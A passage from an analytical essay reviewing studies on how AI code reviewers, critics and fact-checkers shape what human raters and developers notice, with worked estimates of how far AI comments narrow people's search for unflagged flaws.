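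Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain the thinking behind it. Maja Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT and devised its search procedure, but the post says that earlier research of that kind dealt with simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. The team put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall, because developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer's comments to maximize this value:

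P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a comment takes 1 unit of effort and a false alarm wastes 3 more. If catching a real bug saves 10 units, a comment is worth making when it is at least 31% likely to be right. If catching the bug saves only 2, the threshold rises to 80%. A reviewer that follows this rule therefore leaves out many small flaws that are probably real.

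Acting on false alarms can do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which involved no human reviewers, one AI model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed them before submission. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by Codex running GPT-5.5, the share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. With the roles reversed, it fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, so the review must have broken some working programs. That supports OpenAI's caution about precision. But the cost formula omits how the reviewer's comments, or its silence, affect the developer's own search. If developers look less carefully after a review, each flaw the reviewer withholds becomes more likely to survive.

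According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer currently flags only issues in the two highest priority classes, P0 and P1. The owners of a codebase can change what counts by writing guidelines. For those who want typos flagged, the documentation suggests an instruction to treat them as P1. Without such an instruction, an empty review is not evidence that the code is free of lesser faults, since the reviewer would not have reported them.

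Trębacz and colleagues choose the opposite balance for automated checks used while training a coding model, accepting some false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. They warn that one checker for both purposes could fail at both. A critic that helps raters falls between the two. Its critiques have to be precise enough for a person to trust and check, like a developer's review, but the raters' scores go into training, where a missed flaw may matter more than a false alarm.

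Independent tests suggest that precision has come with a tradeoff. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments on 184 pull requests into tests. It then gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent and checked whether the agent's revised code passed the tests.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
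|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |

Codex made a quarter as many comments as Claude Code but did equally well on the behavioural tests, falling behind only on the structural ones. If behavioural faults are more serious, this is roughly what OpenAI was aiming for. But the benchmark scores tools against human comments, so a tool gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human reviewers missed.

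For narrowing, the overlap between human and AI comments matters more than the ranking. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that all four tools together passed only 41.5% of the tests, although 84% of their comments were useful. The post attributes the gap to the tools looking at different things than human reviewers do. No tool covered most of the human reviewers' issues well enough to get them fixed, even when the four tools' results were combined. A developer who relied on AI review instead of human review would therefore miss many flaws that people can find.

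*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures recall on 584 real defects drawn from reported problems in existing software. The strongest AI reviewers found about a third, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Suppose a developer working alone would find half of such defects, and accepts 90% of a reviewer's correct flags. With a reviewer that flags a third of the defects, the pair finds more than the developer would alone as long as the developer still finds more than 30% of the unflagged ones. With a reviewer that flags 8.1%, the pair finds fewer if the developer's detection rate on the unflagged defects falls from 50% to 46%.

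OpenAI's own figures mostly describe how developers respond to its reviewer's comments. Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of comments, and more than 80% of reactions are positive. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written ones. These rates are an imperfect measure of quality, because developers may accept trivial comments and ignore correct ones. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls several comments on her old code that she thought were wrong until she spent an hour investigating them. She adds that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they do not maintain. Most raters also judge code they do not maintain, which is a problem for the argument that a flaw is easy to confirm once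 it is pointed out.

The post warns that teams could over-rely on the reviewer by treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz says in the talk that OpenAI has already started to see people rely on it as their means of verification. The company also reports that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes. This is encouraging, but like the totals from 2022, it combines what the reviewer catches with what people find themselves. To separate the two, someone would have to watch developers work on code with known flaws, with and without an AI review.

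## Professional developers reviewing code from a ChatGPT review

OpenAI's researchers did not report, in 2022 or in 2024, how often assisted raters found flaws that the critic had missed. An experiment with professional developers comes much closer to answering that question. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted flaws in small programs and had ChatGPT review them, and it caught fewer than half of the flaws. They then compared developers who started from ChatGPT's review with developers who reviewed the same programs alone. Developers who started from the review did much the same work as CriticGPT's contractors, who also began with the machine's comments, although the developers were not labelling training data.

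### One task with three starting points

The researchers used six programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 flaws across the 12 versions, with one to seven in each. Most were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code, overlong methods or documentation that does not match what the program does. About a fifth of the flaws in Java and a third of those in Python were functional defects. The researchers avoided bugs that would crash the program, because reviewers would spot them too easily and a developer would be unlikely to submit such code for review.

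Twenty-nine developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, wrote the 72 reviews in the analysis. They wrote 24 from scratch. For another 24, they started with a review that ChatGPT Plus, then running GPT-4, had written in response to a one-line request for a detailed code review. For the remaining 24, they started with a list of every planted flaw. The researchers had written this list and had ChatGPT reword it, but they told the developers it was generated automatically, to imitate a future tool that misses nothing important.

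Most developers took part in more than one condition, each time with a different program. Each program appeared equally often in every condition, so differences between conditions cannot come from some having easier code. The comments appeared in the code editor next to the lines they referred to, and developers could keep, reword or delete them and add their own.

### More issues, but no more of the planted flaws

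In the table, an issue is any complaint in a review, valid or not. The figures are averages per review unless marked otherwise, and the row for issues that developers added is calculated from the other rows.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
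| Issues that developers added (derived) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of what ChatGPT gave them, although the mean counts in the table, 7.1 out of 8.8, give 81%. The two figures can differ because an average of percentages weights short and long reviews equally.

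Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about four more issues per review, and their reviews averaged 27.8 sentences, compared with 16.3 for unaided reviews. The median review found half of the planted flaws either way. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments, which both judges rated as low severity, praised a method's logic and suggested that some explanatory notes might help. But ChatGPT missed a bug in the number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

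The researchers conclude that the ChatGPT review helped developers find more low-severity issues but not more serious ones. The two judges agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. The conclusion about serious flaws depends mainly on the planted ones.

Starting from a ChatGPT review did not save time either. Assisted reviews took longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. They suggest that even a correct comment takes time to read and check against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem at Meta. In a randomized trial, reviews took longer when reviewers could see code changes suggested by an AI, apparently because they felt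 obliged to vet each one. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the suggestions to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer.

Confidence hardly changed, even among developers whose list contained every planted flaw. Tufano and colleagues think this is because comments point to possible problems without helping the reviewer understand the program.

### Estimating how many unflagged flaws developers found

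ChatGPT's reviews already contained an average of 42% of the planted flaws. In the earlier formula, *c* is therefore 0.42, and *h*, the unaided rate, is about 0.50. Suppose that assisted developers had kept every planted flaw ChatGPT flagged and had searched for the others as well as unaided developers did. They would have found

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

or 71% of the planted flaws. If they had kept only 89% of the flagged ones, they would have found 66%. In fact they found 50%, so their rate for unflagged flaws must have been lower. Rearranging the formula gives

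*h′* = (0.50 − 0.42·*a*) / 0.58

where *a* is the share of flagged planted flaws that developers kept. With *a* at 1, *h′* is 14%. With *a* at 0.89, it is 22%. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review therefore seem to have found between about one in seven and one in five of the flaws it left out, while unaided developers found half of all the planted flaws.

The lower figure may be nearer the truth, because the 89% covers all of ChatGPT's issues, including trivial ones that a developer might reasonably delete. When the researchers supplied a list of only planted flaws, developers kept nearly all of them. Out of 100 planted flaws, then, ChatGPT would flag 42 and the developer would keep them all, while an unaided developer would find 21 of those 42. Of the other 58, the assisted developer would find 8 and the unaided developer 29. Both would find 50 in total, since the assisted developer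 would find 21 more of the flaws ChatGPT flagged and 21 fewer of the rest.

A critic with GPT-4's recall in this experiment is therefore at the break-even point, where narrowing cancels all of its benefit. The break-even value in the prescribing study was similar, at 0.41, although participants there also had to deal with false alerts.

Tufano and colleagues did not calculate a rate for unflagged flaws, but they also write that seeing ChatGPT's review seems to have biased developers, who barely identified any planted flaws beyond those the review flagged. They call this a warning to companies and recommend showing the automatic review only after the reviewer has finished a manual one.

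### Weaknesses of the estimate

The 42% in this calculation is a mean, while both 50% figures are medians. If the mean share of flaws found was 55% in both groups, *h′* would be between 22% and 30%. If it was 45%, *h′* would be between 5% and 13%. Either way, the rate for unflagged flaws would still be far below the unaided rate.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for the program, the type of flaw and the reviewer's experience. It estimated that ChatGPT's review had an effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a planted flaw, but the published standard error gives a 95% range from half the unaided odds to double. For a developer who finds 50% of the flaws alone, that range is 33% to 66% with help. Its top just reaches the 66% to 71% that assisted developers would have found if their attention had not narrowed at all.

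The data therefore best support a large fall in *h′*, but 24 reviews per condition are too few to establish it firmly. The true margin may be even wider, because flaws found in the same review are not independent. Each version of a program also had only one ChatGPT review, so the 42% comes from just 12 reviews. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small and ask others to replicate it.

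The flaws GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. If unaided developers found 65% of the flaws it flagged and 39% of those it missed, they would still have found 50% overall. Narrowing would then be a fall from 39%, rather than 50%, to between 14% and 22%, so the effect would be smaller.

Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. If attention had not narrowed, both groups would have found the same share of the unflagged flaws. Since they found the same share overall, they would also have found the same share of the flagged ones. Unaided developers would then have spotted 89% to 100% of the flagged flaws, as many as people who had those flaws pointed out to them. That is unlikely, because the unaided developers found only half of the planted flaws in total.

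The researchers published their data and materials, so an analyst could replace this estimate with a direct count. The paper itself gives only the overall share found in each condition. The same test is possible with OpenAI's 2022 dataset.

### What developers still found for themselves

Developers given ChatGPT's review added an average of 4.7 issues of their own, while unaided developers reported 7.7. As in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, some of this difference may only reflect issues that were already on ChatGPT's list. The planted flaws help settle the question, because assisted developers found no more of them in total than unaided developers did, even though ChatGPT had supplied a good share.

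Developers given the complete list, which was short and accurate, reported about as many further issues as developers given no list. The list contained four planted flaws on average, and developers added another 5.6 issues. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted flaws, leaving roughly 5.7 others.

This is relevant to the choice of critique length that OpenAI's researchers faced with CriticGPT, but it doesn't settle it. The two lists differed in accuracy as well as length, and ChatGPT's longer list must have included some issues that developers would otherwise have added. The further issues were also mostly less serious than the planted ones, so they are weak evidence of whether a reviewer given a short list would find an important flaw missing from it.

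Developers who started from a ChatGPT review were also more likely to comment on the same parts of the program as each other. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it, but together the assisted reviews covered 371 different lines of code, 23% fewer than the 484 covered by unaided reviews.

Part of this overlap is automatic, because everyone who keeps the same comment marks the same lines. But the researchers also give an example from the Java number converter, where three unaided reviewers reported a total of eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three reviewers who had ChatGPT's review reported only three. Such overlap would make pooling several raters' judgements less useful. The line counts do not directly show where anyone looked, since a developer may read a line carefully and have nothing to say about it.

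Existing comments can also help reviewers find bugs. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find specific kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment may therefore help reviewers find similar flaws while drawing their attention away from different ones. An average over all planted flaws would combine both effects.

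### ChatGPT's comments compared with human reviewers' comments

The harm from narrowing depends on how much the AI's list overlaps with what people would have found anyway. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) measured this overlap in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They collected 447 comments in which human reviewers asked for an improvement, taken from 179 pull requests on real projects, and had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review the same files. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but raised only 10% of the issues they raised.

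ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments, or 6.6 per pull request, that matched nothing a human reviewer had written. The researchers checked a sample of 292 and judged about 40% of them meaningful. If the sample is representative, a team would get between two and three valid new suggestions on each pull request, along with about four that were not worth making.

That is worthwhile if human reviewers still find what they found before, but not if they read ChatGPT's comments first and their attention narrows as much as the estimate suggests. An *h′* of 14% to 22%, against an unaided rate of 50%, means that reviewers find unflagged flaws at roughly 28% to 43% of their usual rate. Of every 100 issues that human reviewers used to raise, ChatGPT would flag 10 and the reviewers would find 25 to 39 of the other 90, so more than half would go unmentioned. This calculation applies a rate from small programs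 with planted flaws to large projects, so it only illustrates how many issues could be missed. Crupi and colleagues also recommend using the AI's review as an additional check after a manual one.

The low overlap is partly due to the method. ChatGPT received one changed file at a time, although giving it more files made its comments match the human ones even less often.

AI and human reviewers also make different kinds of comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested code improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge. A reviewer who focuses on the AI's comments would tend to neglect these things.

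The list can also omit serious flaws. Amro and Alalfi (2025, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*) ran Copilot's review tool on code with known security vulnerabilities. It commented mostly on style and typos, and frequently missed critical vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. For such flaws, *c* would be close to zero, and finding them would depend on the human reviewer's own search.

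### Stronger AI reviewers

The AI reviewers available in 2026 catch far more than GPT-4 did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. The best AI reviewer tested, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from about five months earlier. On the benchmark CR-Bench-v2, the strongest reviewers caught only about a third of the defects, so the share caught varies a great deal with the choice of bugs and code.

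A critic that catches 71.9% of bugs would help overall even if narrowing were as strong as estimated in 2024. A developer who finds half of the bugs alone would find 70% to 76% with such a critic, compared with 78% to 86% if there were no narrowing. That is a loss of 8 to 10 percentage points, smaller than the 16 to 21 in the experiment with GPT-4 because this critic leaves fewer bugs unflagged.

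The remaining loss would fall on the kinds of bug that AI reviewers tend to miss. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large and varied changes, on less severe bugs, and on bugs that can only be recognized by knowing code elsewhere in the project. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code. By the same arithmetic, if the critic catches a kind of bug less than 42% of the time, an assisted developer would find fewer bugs of that kind than an unaided one. *h′* also may not stay constant as critics improve, because developers who learn that the AI is usually right could search even less for what it missed.

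Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment with one of these stronger models. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers without people, and still cite Tufano and colleagues' results as a reason not to over-trust AI reviews. Several later studies involved people, but none measured how many flaws the human reviewers found that the AI had not flagged.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people to accept or reject nine real changes to Python programs. For each change, participants saw GPT-4o's recommendation either alone, with a list of comments, or with the comments and detailed explanations attached to the code. They reported the most trust in the version with detailed explanations, but they followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when it came with comments and no detailed explanations.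 Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may lead people to question the AI more.

An error in assigning tasks left the three versions with different mixes of code changes, which may account for some of that difference. Fewer than half of the participants worked as software developers. High agreement is also hard to interpret here, because nobody reviewed the changes without the AI, and following a correct recommendation is not over-reliance. (The 89% has nothing to do with the 89% of issues kept in 2024, which concerned individual comments.)

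An eye-tracking experiment shows more directly how a label can shift attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review four short Python files, all written by people. In some files, the researchers labelled one or two passages as AI-written. Participants looked longer at a passage when it was labelled, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but they scanned it no more closely. The labelled passages were also highlighted, and the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so suspicion of AI may not be the only reason people looked longer.

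Reviewers had at most ten minutes per file, so a reviewer who lingered on a marked passage may have had less time for the rest of the file. AI comments also mark passages and could have the same effect, but Khojah and colleagues did not test them. They planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled code to make the task realistic, and chose not to score whether reviewers found the faults.

Developers are mostly positive about AI reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had made them worse, and 68% said it had made them faster. These answers differ sharply from the 2024 measurements. Better models may explain the difference, but people also have trouble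 noticing the flaws they miss, and a longer review can feel like a better one. In the survey, developers who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded developers are more likely to use it.

Among developers who had seen AI comments on code they were reviewing, 57% used them to understand the change or guide their attention, so what the AI comments mention already shapes the way many people read code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared an AI review shown upfront with an assistant that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the upfront review, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Reviewers may therefore choose the arrangement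 that Tufano and colleagues warn against.

The survey by Newman and colleagues also offers some support for the idea that critics broaden attention. In it, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent since AI began writing code, and 14% disagreed. In interviews, some said that AI review now handled small defects, which left them free to think about larger questions. Others said their focus had shifted because they had too much code to read line by line. A developer who no longer reads every line is more likely to miss a small bug that the AI didn't flag, even if they have become better at judging the design.

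## Google DeepMind's fact-checkers: which kinds of help raters over-trust

Developers in the code review experiments saw an AI's conclusions, either as comments they could keep or as a recommendation they could follow. An AI can instead show people the material it gathered, such as sources, and let them draw their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues compared these kinds of help in a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. The company's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the worry behind such work, which is that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, leaving little benefit in having a person check.

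Raters had to decide whether one marked sentence in an AI's answer was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. The raters were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, and they were not selected for skill at checking facts.

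The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written examples. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs returned "accurate", the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

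### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The AI was more accurate overall than unaided raters (87.7% against 75.1%), so people could improve on it only where it was unusually weak, and those cases could be identified by its low confidence. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. The combined verdicts were right for 89.3% of all sentences, better than either the AI or the raters alone.

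The gain is small because people decided only about 15% of the cases. Raising accuracy on those 280 sentences from 60.5% to 71.3% adds about 30 correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the whole set. Routing by confidence makes good use of raters' time, but they would never see the other 1,638 sentences, where the AI was confident. It was right on about 92% of those, which leaves roughly 125 errors, about three-fifths of all the errors remaining after the two sets of verdicts are combined.

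Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing the cut-off.

When raters could see the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this extra gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first experiment and the assisted ones came from a later experiment that earlier participants could join. Comparing separate groups of raters who worked in the same period with different kinds of help gives a better idea of what the evidence contributed.

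### Nine kinds of help

For that comparison, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, from search results alone to everything including its confidence. The last group saw a debate between two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned all the assisted groups that the AI's information could be misleading.

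The table gives raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The researchers made this split even for groups that never saw the verdict. Where the paper's text gives no percentage, the table shows the direction of any statistically significant change from unaided accuracy.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
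| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict only | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (derived) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | lower |
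| Debate | no clear change | no clear change |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) objects to measures that only count whether people accept or reject advice, because a person who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the same sentences, and they call a result over-reliance only if the help made raters less accurate.

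By that measure, showing a verdict with reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall and 86% of the time when the AI was right. This implies they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. Out of 100 low-confidence sentences, this help would add about nine correct answers where the AI was right and lose six or seven where it was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence would add about five where the AI was right and one where it was wrong.

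If these rates held for other sentences, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict would work better than showing evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI's own verdicts would be more accurate than those of raters who had seen them. Raters would probably do better on easier sentences, so these thresholds are only illustrative. Still, they may explain why the researchers advise testing a form of help on the cases people will actually receive after routing, not on a general sample.

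The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Both kinds of help that combined reasoning with a verdict lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001 for each). The overall benefit of search results with quotations had a p-value of 0.023, in a study that compared nine kinds of help with no help. If those comparisons were independent and none of the help worked, at least one result that strong would appear about one time in five.

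The results also don't prove that a bare verdict is safe. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence had log odds of a correct answer 0.356 lower than unaided raters, a barely statistically significant difference. The largest drop among the forms of help without a significant effect was 0.343. Those forms include the bare verdict and the ones with no verdict, and a larger experiment might find that some of them are harmful too.

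Raters who saw a debate did not over-rely on the AI, but the debate did not help them when the AI was right. They had to read twice as much text as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some of them ignored it. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. All nine kinds of help made raters slower, and raters who saw only search results took the longest.

### Bonuses and practice

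To test whether raters over-rely on AI to save effort, the researchers offered some of them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, although their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict. It seems to have made people work harder on difficult sentences without making them more willing to reject a well-argued mistake.

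Practice changed the results more. By a later round, raters from the same pool had gained more experience with this task and with similar tasks for other teams. Their unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the earlier comparison. Search results and quotations no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

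Combining the AI's verdicts with the raters' still worked. The combination was right for 90.3% of all sentences when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had the evidence, so the two-point advantage that evidence seemed to give earlier almost disappeared among practised raters. Practice may not explain all of their improvement, because better raters may have been more likely to come back. Either way, a method that helps newcomers may be useless or harmful for the experienced contractors who often judge AI output.

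### Wrong verdicts and missing flaws

The task gave raters little chance to show narrowing, because the researchers had marked the sentence to be judged and asked only whether it was accurate. A rater judging a whole answer has to decide which parts to examine and may stop before reaching an unflagged flaw. The experiment is better evidence about whether raters accept false claims, such as the hallucinated flaws that CriticGPT sometimes reported.

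Wrong verdicts can cause two different harms. Calling an accurate sentence inaccurate is like reporting a hallucinated flaw. If the verdict instead calls an inaccurate sentence accurate, the error is closer to missing a real flaw, and a rater who follows the verdict misses it too. Jain and colleagues combine the two errors in their results. Separate figures would reveal more about missed flaws, but the comparison would still be imperfect because an "accurate" verdict is more reassuring than a critique that doesn't mention the problem.

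The AI's reasoning could also narrow what raters checked within a single sentence. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate, and the reasoning listed the claims the AI had identified. The instructions warned raters that the list might be incomplete, but a rater who checked only the listed claims could still approve a sentence containing a false claim the AI had missed. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

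### Evidence alone in open-ended critique

A critic could show raters only evidence, such as relevant passages from the answer or quotes from a source, without saying what is wrong. Raters would then have to reach their own conclusions, which might make hallucinated flaws easier to reject. But in fact-checking, the researchers had already chosen the sentence, and the evidence only helped raters judge it. In a long answer, the critic's choice of passages also directs where raters look, so showing only evidence could still narrow their attention.

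Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, studied how people use selected passages that come without a verdict. Online workers classified texts, for example by deciding whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults. Some saw highlighted passages, which the researchers had graded for usefulness, and a comparison group saw plain text. Highlighting made the work easier but did not improve accuracy. Poor highlighting could lower accuracy, even though it came with no argument and the workers could have found the right passage themselves in the full text.

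Highlighting does not always stop people noticing serious errors. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected machine translations with or without highlights on possible errors. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers, and the translators caught most of them with each of the three kinds of highlight tested. But the researchers produced the highlights after planting the errors, so the highlights may have covered many of them, and the result does not show how well the translators searched the unmarked text.

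*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) directly tested how raters handle errors that the AI has not marked. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors as minor or major, and the translators could change, remove or add marks. The marks identify suspected errors without explaining them, so they lie somewhere between bare evidence and a full critique.

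The researchers also corrupted some translations and made sure the AI left the corrupted part unmarked. Translators with AI help marked it in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those working alone. This is the opposite of narrowing, and it counts against the claim that AI marks always weaken people's search.

The corrupted passages were easy to notice, though. In one, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never". Seeing the AI miss such an obvious error may also have made translators more careful, in a way that a subtle error would not. They accepted 84% of its marks in the text just before a corrupted passage and 73% just after.

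Assisted translators were more likely to mark the nonsense but less likely to lower the score because of it. They gave the corrupted version a lower score than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators working alone. If a developer used these scores in RLHF, a flaw that a rater marked but did not penalize might have little effect on training.

Assistance also changed how translators judged ordinary passages. They marked an average of 1.63 errors per passage with help and 0.45 without, while the AI marked 1.51. The average score they gave fell from 81.8 without help to 76.7 with it. When the AI marked nothing, translators also marked nothing in nearly nine out of ten cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI missed few errors, but the same thing would happen if translators had stopped looking. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what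 unaided translators found in the same passages.

With assistance, the correlation between two translators' scores also rose from 0.376 to 0.533. The researchers consider this closer agreement a sign of better ratings, and it does make the ranking of translation systems more stable. But translators can also agree because they started from the same marks.

### Asking for a judgement first

Another way to limit an AI's influence is to have people commit to a judgement before they see its advice. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order for code review but did not test it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included it in an experiment with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements with reasons. It was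 right about the main ingredient 75% of the time.

In one version, participants chose before seeing the advice and could then change their minds. In another, they had to ask for the advice, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call all three "cognitive forcing" designs because they are meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different one. This makes the experiment relevant to narrowing, because participants had to find something missing from the AI's list. They found it 49% of the time without help, but only 8% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and explanations immediately. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, still far below the unaided rate.

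In the earlier formula, *h* is 0.49 and *h′* is 0.08 or 0.27. The comparison with critiques isn't exact, because participants could replace only one ingredient. Accepting the AI's suggestion meant giving up their own, while a rater can report a critic's flaw and still add others. The 27% combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a short delay.

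Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, though overall they were about as accurate with either. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to use. When the AI was wrong, only participants who enjoy demanding mental work did significantly better at choosing both ingredients with the forcing designs than with immediate advice.

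Experts, by contrast, may hardly revise their first judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. After seeing the AI's results, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. That was about 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI.

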